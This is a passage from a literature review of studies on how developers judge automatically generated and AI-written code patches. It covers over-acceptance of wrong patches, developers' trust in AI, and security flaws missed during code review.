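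The group with patches didn't fix more bugs than the other group, and wasn't noticeably faster. Of its 12 submissions, seven were supplied patches left unchanged, one was a supplied patch with a small edit, and four were the participants' own. Those who used a supplied patch "overwhelmingly picked the wrong patch", though the paper doesn't give the number. This shows that these participants were poor at finding the right patch, even though the researchers had repeatedly reminded them that passing the tests didn't prove a patch correct. It doesn't show that wrong patches were especially attractive, because four of the five patches were wrong and people who picked at random would also have been wrong 80% of the time.

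Screen recordings hint at why. Participants spent only about a fifth of their time looking at the patches, and most of the rest trying to understand the program. They spent just 3% of their time on patches that removed a whole branch of the code, though this was the correct fix for the PHP bug. Small changes may seem safer to a programmer, and often are, but a repair tool can produce many small changes that are wrong.

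Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, came closer to ordinary code review by asking participants to judge patches rather than fix anything. They showed 72 Master's students four or five patches for each of seven real vulnerabilities in Java projects. Seven repair tools had produced the patches, all of which had passed the tests. The students labeled each patch wrong, partly correct or correct, and then chose one to adopt. "Partly correct" meant that a patch removed the vulnerability but might break something else.

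The students had to adopt a patch even if they disliked them all, and for three of the seven vulnerabilities no patch was fully correct, so it would be unfair to count all 281 adoptions of wrong patches as over-trust. The three vulnerabilities that had both correct and wrong patches give a better measure. For these, the students adopted a wrong patch 90 times out of 219, or 41%. Random choices would have given 40%, since two of the five patches were wrong in each case. The students adopted a correct patch 47% of the time, slightly more than the 40% expected from random choices.

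### Rejecting the right patches too

The students' verdicts on individual patches look much more reassuring, since they called only about 10% of the wrong ones correct. Papotti and colleagues conclude that code review is an effective way to filter out bad patches. But their students also rejected most of the good ones. Adding up the counts for each patch gives:

| The patch was | Called wrong | Called partly correct | Called correct |
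|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partly correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

(A chart in the paper says that students recognised 43% of the wrong patches as wrong, which conflicts with the 67% from its own table. The table also has 73 verdicts for each patch, although the paper counts 72 students.)

If any answer other than "correct" counts as a rejection, the students rejected 90% of the wrong patches and 78% of the correct ones. They had little ability to tell the two apart (a sensitivity, d', of about 0.5) and strongly tended to reject patches (a strictness of about 1.0), so a study with only wrong patches would have made them look like excellent reviewers.

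The same calculation works for Eladawy and colleagues' experiment if a wrong submission counts as accepting the wrong patch and a correct submission as accepting the correct one. This is crude, because people could reach either result on their own. It gives a d' of about 1.0 and a strictness of about −1.0, so students were very lenient in this experiment but very strict in the other.

The tasks probably explain a lot of the difference between the 10% and 68% rates. A student who calls a patch wrong in a questionnaire has finished the task, while a student who rejects a patch during debugging still has a bug to fix and perhaps ten minutes left. Most working developers are sometimes in the second position. The rates are therefore weak evidence of which group was better at judging patches, and neither is a good estimate of how professionals behave.

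The students were unnecessarily strict about patches for one vulnerability. Three of the five patches correctly fixed an endless loop by removing useless code, but the students called these three wrong in 56% of cases. One student complained that the patches "just remove parts of the code", while others saw that the code served no purpose. Like the doctoral students with the PHP bug, many of these students seem to have distrusted deletions.

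Experts can also be too strict. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) describes a machine-generated patch that a panel of outside software experts had judged wrong. Researchers who had disagreed about the patch discussed it by email and concluded that it was correct.

### Which wrong patches were convincing

In the experiment by Papotti and colleagues, the number of students who judged a wrong patch correct ranged from zero for the least convincing patch to 15 (21%) for each of the two most convincing ones.

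Part of the difference may come from how the tools work. Two of the seven tools, SeqTrans and TBar, base their patches on patterns from earlier repairs. The others mostly delete, copy or rearrange code already in the program. The students judged 13% of the wrong patches from SeqTrans and TBar to be correct, compared with 7% for the other tools. They also adopted SeqTrans patches far more often than those of any other tool, although only one of its seven patches was correct. Papotti and colleagues suggest that familiar patterns in the patches might explain their appeal.

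This is some evidence for the pessimists' claim that wrong code is more persuasive when it looks conventional. However, the evidence comes from 17 wrong patches for different vulnerabilities, and the researchers didn't set out to test the claim. The participants were also students, who may recognise fewer conventions than professionals do. Experienced reviewers could be more susceptible to a familiar-looking patch or better at spotting its faults.

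### Calling the tool a security tool

After the students had chosen their patches, Papotti and colleagues told them that one of the tools specialised in security and let them change their minds. Half of the students heard this about SeqTrans, which does specialise in security, and the other half heard it about an ordinary repair tool.

In both groups, students adopted significantly more patches from the supposed specialist, whether or not the patches were correct. Among those who heard the truth, 17 switches were from a correct patch to a wrong one, and 36 were from one wrong patch to another. The researchers had expected the true and false labels to have equal effects, but their data were inconclusive.

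Whether this was over-trust depends on what other information the students had. Most had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, so deferring to a specialist tool would have been reasonable if they had nothing else to go on. But they had the code, and some had already picked the right patch. A label should count for little to someone who can judge the code. Professionals with security expertise might therefore have ignored it, but the experiment didn't include any and didn't test whether the more experienced students switched less.

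The label described the tool rather than any particular patch. Developers might react the same way to a patch with "security fix" in its title, but that is a guess.

### What the engineers did better

Tao and colleagues provide the best comparison between professionals and students. Adjusted for the bug, the type of help and years of Java experience, the odds that a submitted fix was correct were 2.8 times as high for engineers as for students, and 2.5 times as high for crowd workers as for students. Each extra year of Java experience raised the odds by a further 13%, and all three results were statistically significant. Experience therefore helped people get their fixes right, as the optimists expect.

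Experience didn't clearly protect developers from bad patches. Engineers, students and crowd workers all did best with a high-quality patch, less well with only the method name, and worst with a low-quality patch. Among the 72 people who reported their Java experience, those above the average of 4.4 years submitted correct fixes 60% of the time with only the method name and 45% of the time with a low-quality patch. Less experienced participants did about as well with only the method name, at 44%, as the more experienced group did with a low-quality patch.

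Bad patches seem to have hurt novices somewhat more than experienced developers, though the paper doesn't give the figure. Good patches also helped novices more, raising them to 74% correct, close to the experienced group's 76%. One would expect this if both groups rely on the patch.

Tao and colleagues tested for interaction effects, which most of the studies of AI assistants did not. They found none between the type of help and either the type of participant (p = 0.57) or years of Java experience (p = 0.55). But the engineers submitted only 68 fixes, or about 23 for each type of help. With so few, the study would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as bad patches cutting students' odds of a correct fix by 86% and leaving engineers' odds unchanged. It would probably miss the difference if bad patches harmed engineers half as much as students.

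The engineers' overall advantage may also be inflated, because participants could skip bugs and the researchers left skipped bugs out of the analysis. Students submitted an average of 4.9 fixes out of a possible five, while engineers submitted 2.4. If the engineers skipped bugs they weren't sure about, their share of correct fixes would overstate their ability to fix bugs, though knowing when to give up is also useful. The students worked in a supervised session with a standard programming tool, while the engineers used a website in their own time, which could also have affected the results.

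All 40 participants in the study by Eladawy and colleagues were graduate or senior undergraduate students, although the description of them as "40 developers with a median of 6 years of experience" suggests professionals. The six years refer to programming of any kind. Their median experience with Java, the language of the study, was 1.75 years.

The researchers found no significant evidence that years of programming changed the effect of the suggestions or helped people rate wrong patches lower than correct ones. They call this surprising and suggest that novices "may already be well equipped" to tell good patches from bad ones. This interpretation is generous, since two thirds of those given a wrong patch submitted a wrong fix.

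The result is also weak evidence about long careers. Only 40 attempts involved a wrong patch, so a correlation between experience and success on those attempts had to be about 0.43 or stronger for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. All but one of the attempts with a correct machine patch succeeded, which left almost no variation for experience to explain. One participant reported 41 years of programming, although the oldest recorded age was 34. The participant may have been an older student whose age was among the 13 the researchers lost, or the figure may have been a typing error. Either way, one extreme value can distort an estimate based on so few people.

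| Study | People | Professionals | Nearest measure of wrong acceptance | Was experience tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 95 | 28 engineers (29%), plus 20 developers among the crowd workers | 67% of fixes wrong with a low-quality patch, 52% with the method name only | Yes, and it helped overall but didn't significantly change the effect of patches |
| Cambronero and colleagues | 12 | None | 7 of 12 submissions were a supplied patch, usually a wrong one | No |
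| Eladawy and colleagues | 40 | None | 68% of attempts with a wrong patch ended in a wrong fix that passed the tests | Yes, with no significant effect |
| Papotti and colleagues | 72 | None | 10% of wrong patches called correct | No |

Papotti and colleagues defend their use of students by citing research in which students and professionals performed similarly when first using a new method. This is reasonable for repair tools, which few people had used. But judging a patch also takes ordinary debugging skill, in which the engineers in the study by Tao and colleagues seem to have had an advantage.

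Facebook had its developers decide which patches from its repair tool, SapFix, to keep. According to Eladawy and colleagues, the developers judged only 48% of the patches correct, and they edited half of those before using them. The developers didn't accept every patch, but without an independent check of the patches, we can't tell whether they rejected the right ones.

### Patches written by language models

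The patches in all four experiments came from repair tools that predate today's language models. These tools often produced odd code, such as a condition on the number of arguments in the middle of a string comparison. A language model is more likely to write a patch with sensible names and helpful comments, which may make errors harder to spot.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on answers from 79 Master's students and 14 professionals, most of whom had at least five years of experience. For each of four real vulnerabilities in Java projects, participants compared a patch by GPT-4o with one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both now superseded), chose the better one and explained why. One vulnerability allowed a specially made zip file to write outside its target folder if a neighbouring folder's name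 began with the same letters, as `/safedir-private` does with `/safedir`.

The experiment could not measure how often participants accepted wrong patches, because it included none. The researchers had checked that all eight patches fixed the vulnerability and kept the program working. They also told participants that the patches compiled and passed the relevant tests.

In their explanations, students mentioned security in 49% of answers and professionals in 27%. Professionals more often praised good coding practices, such as sensible variable names, which came up in 14% of their answers and 3% of the students'. Both differences were significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. However, the tests treated each person's four answers as independent, and the 14% is only eight answers, which might have come from two or three people.

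Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have assumed the patches were correct because they knew the patches had passed the tests. This habit would be worrying, because reviewers who move on to style once the tests pass would miss wrong patches that pass the tests, which automated repair tends to produce.

But the professionals may have been right to cite security less often, because both patches were secure. Students said in 23% of their answers that the patch they chose fixed the vulnerability adequately, or more adequately than the other, and professionals said so in 11%. Perhaps the professionals saw that both patches worked and compared them on other qualities, while some students imagined a difference in security. If one patch in each pair had been wrong, the two explanations would have predicted opposite results. Professionals who took correctness for granted would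 have chosen the neater patch even when it was wrong, while those who had checked would have begun citing security.

The researchers propose a follow-up in which some participants start from deliberately wrong patches and can edit them freely. This study would show whether people carry the errors into their own fixes, as many participants did with the older tools.

Company records offer a more indirect check. If reviewers let more faulty AI-written code through, its developers should have to fix it more often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that, at one company, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to follow their own changes with a bug fix within a week when the changes were AI-written. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to follow them with a new feature, so the developers may just have been busier. The difference between the two increases was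 far from significant (p = 0.78), and fixes within a week would reveal only faults that show up quickly.

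## Whether developers who distrust AI catch more of its errors

Experienced developers report somewhat less trust in AI than beginners do, but there is little evidence that this helps them catch its errors. The surveys don't record which outputs people accepted. The experiments on trust in machine-written patches used only sound patches, so any patch that a distrustful participant rejected was sound.

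### What developers report

The most widely quoted figures on developers' trust in AI come from Stack Overflow's yearly survey. In the 2025 survey, 2.6% of experienced developers highly trusted AI output and 20% highly distrusted it, according to the online magazine ShiftMag. According to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), 6.1% of people learning to code highly trusted it.

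Learners were more than twice as likely to report high trust, but both groups of enthusiasts were tiny. About 97% of experienced developers and 94% of learners did not highly trust AI, so this gap can't explain a large difference in what the two groups accept. If people who trusted it "somewhat" also count, the share is 37% among learners and about 30% among all respondents. (The overall figure is 29% in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) and 31% on the results page of the 2026 survey.)

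Learners trusted AI's output more but liked the tools less. Only 53% of them viewed AI tools favourably, compared with 60% of all respondents.

The Stack Overflow survey does not use a random sample. As Our World in Data points out, anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who still visit the site may be more sceptical of AI than those who have stopped.

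Stack Overflow (2026) reports that over 87% of survey respondents had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but much of the increase may come from a change in the question's wording. Respondents now chose among several statements, and the most popular, with 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16% trusted AI for low-risk tasks only. Someone who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could honestly choose either statement in 2026. Only 7% trusted AI with important decisions. The headline results don't compare experienced developers with beginners.

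Many developers use AI despite distrusting it. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 users of Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output, so at least 33% did both. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) describes a similar "trust paradox", in which 30% of respondents trusted AI little or not at all while over 80% thought it had made them more productive. Developers who use AI despite distrusting it presumably still accept much of its output, since otherwise it would be of little use to them.

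Developers who distrust AI notice some of its errors. In the 2025 survey, 66% of developers said they were spending more time fixing AI code that was almost right. But people can't report the errors they missed, so the survey can't show what share they catch.

### Senior developers and the security of AI code

Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, asked 105 people about security in particular. About half were students, hobbyists or others who didn't describe themselves as professional developers. The group sizes below follow from the published percentages:

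| | Up to 2 years | 3 to 5 years | 6 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43 | 29 | 33 |
| Not at all confident that AI code is secure | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| Spend more time on security review of AI code than of their own | 47% | 48% | 39% |
| Don't spend more time on it | 29% | 14% | 15% |

In the most experienced group, five of 33 people had no confidence at all, compared with two of 43 in the least experienced group. That is about three times the rate, but a gap this large would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.23), and the researchers didn't test it for significance.

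Despite their lower confidence, the seniors were the least likely to say that they spent extra time on security reviews. The differences in review time among the three groups were not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.03, against a threshold of 0.016). The answers also don't show that seniors check less, because they may already review their own code so carefully that AI code gets no extra time.

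The respondents also rated their own skill at writing secure code, with and without AI. Among those with the longest careers (probably about ten people), 70% considered themselves advanced without AI, but only 10% did with it, and half rated themselves beginners with it. Among students, the share who considered themselves advanced rose from 0% without AI to 23% with it. Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that senior developers know more about the flaws in AI code, while juniors may overestimate themselves.

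The researchers consider the self-ratings without AI "reasonably objective" because these ratings correlated at 0.94 with years of experience. The percentages in the researchers' table imply a correlation of only about 0.63. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people with longer careers rate themselves more highly, not that they write safer code.

If the seniors' ratings are accurate, they are evidence against the idea that distrusting AI protects developers from its errors. A developer who caught every insecure suggestion would write code as secure with AI as without it, so seniors who think AI makes their code less secure apparently also think they miss some of its flaws.

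### Rejecting sound patches from a machine

Experiments with repair tools come closer to measuring the effect of distrust. For *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (2020), Alarcon, Walter and colleagues recruited 51 programmers with an average of eight years of experience. Each reviewed five patches for C programs. Some saw patches by a human, whom the researchers introduced as an experienced programmer. Others saw patches from GenProg, a repair tool that builds its patches from the program's existing code.

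Participants were willing to use 76% of the human patches but only 41% of GenProg's (p = 0.003). Yet all of the patches were sound. The researchers had chosen GenProg patches that closely matched earlier ones which experts had rated as correct or at least plausible. Participants who saw GenProg's patches therefore rejected more than half of a set of usable fixes. (These figures leave out one of the five patches, because the human version was such a small change that everyone in one group approved it.)

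Participants made 90 negative comments about how well GenProg's patches would perform, compared with 42 about the human ones. If some of the patches had been wrong, the same suspicion would probably have led them to reject more of the wrong ones too.

The two groups saw different code, though, and GenProg's patches often look odd to programmers. Participants may have disliked the code itself more than the fact that a machine wrote it.

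An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers separated the two by showing everyone GenProg patches but telling half of the participants that Bill had written them. The participants were 24 students and 24 professionals, and the professionals averaged 16 years of experience. Students trusted the patches more when they believed a machine had written them, rating them 4.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.4 for "Bill's" (p = 0.035). Professionals showed no significant difference. In both groups, trust in Bill fell sharply over the session while trust in GenProg barely changed, perhaps because people expect a human to write normal-looking code.

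The word "machine" didn't make either group more suspicious of the patches. The reluctance that Alarcon and colleagues found probably had more to do with how GenProg's patches looked. Suspicion based on a patch's appearance gives little protection against wrong patches that look conventional.

The earlier experiment can't show whether experience changed people's reactions to the label, because only 12 people in each group saw each label and the researchers analysed students and professionals separately. Students spent less time on each successive patch, even though the patches became more complex, while professionals showed no significant drop. This might mean that the professionals stayed careful for longer, but the experiment included no wrong patches, so it couldn't show whether any extra care was useful.

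### Experience and attitudes to repair tools

In a much larger survey, *How do developers really feel about bug fixing?*, Winter, Bowes and colleagues gave 386 developers a short description of automated program repair and asked what they thought of it. They found no link between years of experience and general attitude. A survey of this size would almost certainly have detected even a moderately strong link, so this null result is more informative than those from the small experiments.

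More experienced developers were slightly more inclined to think that human patches are more reliable than automatic ones (Kendall's tau was 0.11 in absolute value). If two developers differ in both experience and their answer, the more experienced one has more faith in human patches about 55% of the time. The paper's wording on the direction of this correlation is confusing, but its conclusion makes sense if "strongly agree" had the lowest score. More experienced developers also cared slightly more about whether patches were correct and slightly less about how quickly the tool produced them.

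The links may be weak partly because nearly everyone was worried, which left little room for experienced developers to worry more than others. Almost 70% felt positive about using a repair tool, but 89% agreed that they would worry about the accuracy of its patches.

The survey is limited evidence about today's assistants because participants were reacting to a general idea rather than a tool they had used, and half had four years or less of professional experience. Winter and colleagues also cite three surveys in which experienced developers were more sceptical of related tools, such as programs that predict where bugs will occur, or saw less need for them.

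Given three kinds of tool, 88% of the participants preferred the one that offers several fixes and lets the developer choose. When they explained this preference, nearly half mentioned the need for human judgement. Wanting to make the decision oneself is a sensible response to distrust, but it doesn't make the decision easier. In the experiment by Cambronero and colleagues, where the task was also to choose among several fixes, the doctoral students who used a supplied patch mostly picked a wrong one.

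### Experienced developers who misjudged their speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

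Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

This shows that the developers misjudged their speed, but not that they missed errors. Carefully checking suggestions and rewriting bad ones takes time that a developer could save by accepting them unread, so good checking might partly explain the slowdown.

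The trial gives a reason to doubt developers' accounts of their own work with AI. The participants knew their projects very well and had just finished the tasks, but they still misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Developers who say in a survey that they review AI code carefully could be similarly mistaken, though judging time and judging code are different skills.

The slowdown may no longer hold. In an update on a later study, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. The estimates may also understate the benefit, because developers held back some work that they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Many were also running AI agents on several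 tasks at once, which makes the time for any one task hard to interpret. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, but can't say by how much.

In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier gap between belief and reality in mind. If so, knowing about a common mistake made them more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate. Similarly, developers who have heard that AI code is often wrong may become more cautious without getting better at judging it.

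### Why general doubt doesn't find the error

Suppose two reviewers read code equally well. Each sees the fault in one out of every five wrong patches and never sees a fault in a correct one. The trusting reviewer expects 10% of the AI's patches to be wrong, and the doubtful reviewer expects 30%.

Both reject any patch in which they see a fault. When they look at a patch and see nothing wrong, each should become only slightly more confident, because they would miss most faults anyway:

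| Reviewer | Chance that a patch is wrong, before reading | After reading and seeing no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 10% | 8% |
| Doubtful | 30% | 26% |

The doubtful reviewer still thinks the patch is three times as likely to be right as wrong. If a missed error is only twice as harmful as a needless rejection, both reviewers should accept the patch. If 20 of 100 patches are wrong, each reviewer catches four of the wrong ones and accepts the other 16. Both therefore accept 80% of the wrong patches, although one of them distrusts the AI much more.

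If accepting a wrong patch is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the trusting reviewer should still accept the patches that look fine, while the doubtful one should reject them all. The doubtful reviewer then catches all 20 wrong patches but also rejects all 80 right ones, so doubt has made this reviewer stricter without making them better at telling right patches from wrong ones.

Hardly anyone could work like this for long and keep using AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of the people who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. Most developers with doubts are therefore probably closer to the first case, accepting what looks fine but remaining uneasy about it. The experiment by Eladawy and colleagues seems to have included some people like this.

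### Whether distrust leads to testing

Distrust may help developers tell wrong patches from right ones, rather than just make them reject more of both. The best argument for this is that doubtful developers run the code on awkward inputs, look up the documentation or ask a colleague, as well as rereading the code. This would help because a good test fails on wrong patches and passes on right ones.

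How much distrust helps developers catch errors depends on how well their tests expose them. Suppose distrust leads a developer to test 80% of patches instead of 40%. If the tests expose 60% of ordinary bugs, testing catches 48% of those bugs instead of 24%. If the tests expose only 5% of security flaws, testing catches 4% of the flaws instead of 2%, and still misses 96%.

Some evidence supports the idea that developers who distrust AI catch more of its errors. In the survey by Kudriavtseva and colleagues, 61% of respondents said they were more cautious about deploying AI code than their own, and 44% said they spent more time reviewing its security. Perry and colleagues found that participants who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less, but distrust itself may not have made their code safer. People who know about security could both write safer code and see more of the assistant's mistakes.

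Other evidence suggests that distrust can shorten an inspection. Alarcon and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which programmers trusted working code less, and spent less time reviewing it, when it was hard to read or seemed to come from a less reputable source. When the code was badly organised but came from a reputable source, they examined it for longer and judged it more accurately. The researchers explain this with a theory that people think about something only until they are confident enough to decide. A bad reputation can quickly make a reviewer confident enough to reject the code without finding out whether it works.

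A developer who urgently needs a fix can't dismiss code so easily, and may test it instead. But professionals don't always check code, even when checking takes little effort. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, for instance, hardly anyone asked Copilot about security.

None of these studies measured how much developers trusted AI and then recorded how they tested a mix of right and wrong patches. Such a study could show whether more doubtful developers ran more tests, and whether those tests caught more errors. It would also have to measure what the developers knew, because someone who distrusts the `/safedir` patch but has never heard of the `..` trick might run only tests that the patch passes, and would then probably trust it more.

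## Why experienced reviewers miss errors

An experienced reviewer might approve the flawed `/safedir` patch because they don't know the `..` trick, because they know it but are checking something else, or because they assume the AI got it right. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss security flaws because they aren't looking for them, and often fail to recognise them even when they are looking. There is much less evidence that reviewers review code less strictly because an AI helped write it, though an AI-written review can draw their attention away from errors it doesn't mention.

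### How to tell the reasons apart

Researchers can separate these reasons by changing one condition at a time:

| Why the reviewer missed the flaw | Ask them to look for security flaws | Teach them about the flaw | Tell them a person wrote the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know about it | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
| They aren't looking | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
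| They defer to the AI | May help a little | Little effect | Helps |

The reasons can also combine. In the simplest model:

share who find the flaw = share who look for it × share of those looking who recognise it

Deference to AI could lower either share. A reviewer who trusts the AI may not look, or may notice a strange line and assume it is there for a good reason. So even if asking reviewers to look helps a lot, some of them may have been deferring to the AI before they were asked. Only a comparison with code that seems to come from a person can show how many.

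### Asking reviewers to look

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that let users register for a web service. Most were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The experiment didn't involve AI. The researchers planted two flaws in the code. When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

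The researchers randomly assigned 41 people to be told to focus on security and 33 to get no such instruction. Only one person without the instruction (3%) noticed the password in the log, compared with 19 (46%) of those who got it. Seven people without the instruction (21%) objected to MD5, compared with 25 (61%) of those who got it.

The other 76 people got the same instruction and a security checklist. The paper reports that the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws and all the instructed groups, the share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5.

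Many of the uninstructed reviewers could therefore have found the flaws but weren't looking for them. One said they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Another assumed there would be "some separate security assessment".

If everyone in the instructed group really looked, we can use the model to estimate roughly how many people look without being asked, by dividing the detection rate without instructions by the rate with them. For MD5, 21% divided by 61% is about 35%. For the password in the log, 3% divided by 46% is about 7%. Under this model, teaching everyone that MD5 is weak, without getting more of them to check the algorithm, would raise detection from 21% to at most 35%. Getting everyone to check would raise it to 61% without any teaching. This probably underestimates the benefit of teaching, because people who know that MD5 is weak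 may notice it without trying.

Reviewers with checklists didn't do significantly better than those with the plain instruction, even when the list had only seven items, chosen to fit this code. A reminder to check the algorithm doesn't help a reviewer who thinks the algorithm is fine. One participant with a checklist explained, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable".

### Looking without seeing

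In an earlier experiment, also without AI, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review Java code with one planted vulnerability. Eighty got code open to SQL injection, and the other 66 got code that failed to reject negative numbers. This second flaw let users gain something they shouldn't, much as a request for −5 days of holiday might add five days to an employee's allowance. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

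The table combines the two experiments:

| Flaw | Found without a reminder | Found with a reminder | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81% | 19% |
| No check for negative numbers (2021) | 21% | 32% | 68% |
| MD5 (2022) | 21% | 61% | 39% |
| Password in the log (2022) | 3% | 46% | 54% |

(The 2021 figures follow the same people through both reviews, and the 2022 figures compare separate groups.)

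Of the 80 people who missed the vulnerability in 2021, 20 found it after the warning and 60 never did. Everyone who took a second look had been warned, so some of the 20 might have found it just by rereading the code. The 2022 experiment doesn't have this problem, because each group reviewed the code only once.

The 45 people who never found that flaw had failed to imagine how a user could exploit the code. Unlike someone who trusts MD5, they weren't missing a fact, since every developer knows that numbers can be negative. Asked why they had missed the flaw, they mentioned inattention ten times, a focus on other aspects of the code nine times, and a lack of knowledge or experience only six times. Eight had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. SQL injection may be easier to spot because textbooks describe the attack, so a reviewer can recognise it without having to invent it.

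The researchers planted the ordinary bug to check whether people were making an effort, and 76 of the 146 found it. Those 76 were not significantly more likely than the others to find the vulnerability. This fits Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise, since skill at finding ordinary bugs didn't clearly carry over to security.

### Years of experience and security habits

In both experiments, years of professional experience had no significant effect on whether reviewers found the flaws. In the 2021 experiment, reviewers did significantly better if they reviewed code more often or said that they actively considered vulnerabilities when coding. Reviewers who said they considered vulnerabilities were also more likely to find the leaked password in the 2022 experiment.

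These results don't rule out a benefit from experience. The regressions compare people with different amounts of professional experience but similar security knowledge and habits. If experience helps by teaching people about security, this comparison hides much of the benefit. The estimates are also imprecise. For the leaked password, each step up the scale of professional experience multiplied the odds of finding it by about 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.42. Over three steps, that interval is consistent with anything from a two-thirds fall in the odds to almost a tripling.

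The result for security habits could be partly circular, because people described their habits after the review. Spotting a vulnerability might well have made them more likely to describe themselves as people who think about security.

Experience can help reviewers catch errors. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff by email when sensitive information ends up in logs. Kahneman and Klein think skilled judgement needs this kind of regular feedback.

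### Passwords in plain text until somebody asks

Developers also neglect security when they write code themselves. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) had people program a registration feature that stores users' passwords. They first ran a lab study with 21 computer science students, six of whom worked part-time as developers. They told some students to store passwords securely, some to use an AI tool, and some to do both. The rest got neither instruction.

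Four of the five students given both instructions protected the passwords, compared with none of the five given neither. But the students given neither instruction never managed to store any user data, so they may not have got far enough to think about security.

A student who had only the AI instruction is a clearer example. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a good method of protecting passwords, in the middle of an answer about making the feature work. The student adopted every suggestion in that answer except bcrypt, which left the code less secure than ChatGPT had advised. The student later said they would have stored the passwords securely if the task had been for a company.

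The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 80 freelance developers, who had an average of 9.2 years of software development experience. Of the 40 given no security instruction, 32 first submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, so anyone who got into the database could read them, compared with nine of the 40 given the instruction.

These developers probably would not have predicted this. Of the 40 given the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it. Of the 40 not given it, only six protected the passwords at all in their first submission.

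AI seems to have had little to do with the neglect. Among the people with working code and no security instruction, 17 of the 20 who reported using AI submitted plain-text passwords, and so did 15 of the 18 who didn't use it.

When the researchers asked the 32 developers to make their code secure, half reached the standard that Yardim and colleagues treat as normal for industry. These developers had only needed to be asked, although they could search the web or use AI for the answer. The other half fell short, often by choosing a method too easy to attack. Four of them ended up with Base64, which rewrites text in a different alphabet that anyone can convert back. Two of the four had refused to change their code because they were confident that the passwords were already "encrypted".

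AI may have helped some people make up for what they didn't know. Of the 17 people who used it, 11 reached the standard after the request, compared with 5 of the 15 who didn't use it. This difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16), and people chose whether to use AI.

### Warned about the AI and still convinced

An assistant that suggests insecure code makes it harder for developers to find out what the secure approach is. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelance developers a similar password task under four conditions. In three of them, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest MD5. The researchers tested security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and published guidelines on storing passwords, all of which made participants more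 aware of security. But 32% of those warned that the AI's recommendations were insecure still accepted weak code because they mistakenly thought it was secure, and many of them were confident about it.

Inattention can't easily explain this, because the notice pointed directly at the problem. Either these developers didn't know that MD5 is weak, or they believed the assistant over the warning. The 2022 code-review experiment is a rough comparison, since it also used MD5 but involved no AI. In that experiment, 39% of the reviewers told to focus on security still missed MD5. The two rates are similar, so a lack of knowledge could account for the whole 32%.

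The tasks were different, though, and the 32% may come from very few people. If the four groups were equal in size and only one received the notice, the 32% would be six of 19 people, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 54%. To measure deference, the researchers would also need a group that received the same MD5 code and the same warning, but from a human colleague.

### Whether reviewers go easier on AI code

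Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an AI label directly in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. They recruited 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 55% of whom were at senior level or above. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. For each piece, they randomly chose whether the description said that the author had used AI, and whether it identified the author as a "Level 1" engineer, the most junior grade, or a "Principal" engineer, a very senior one.

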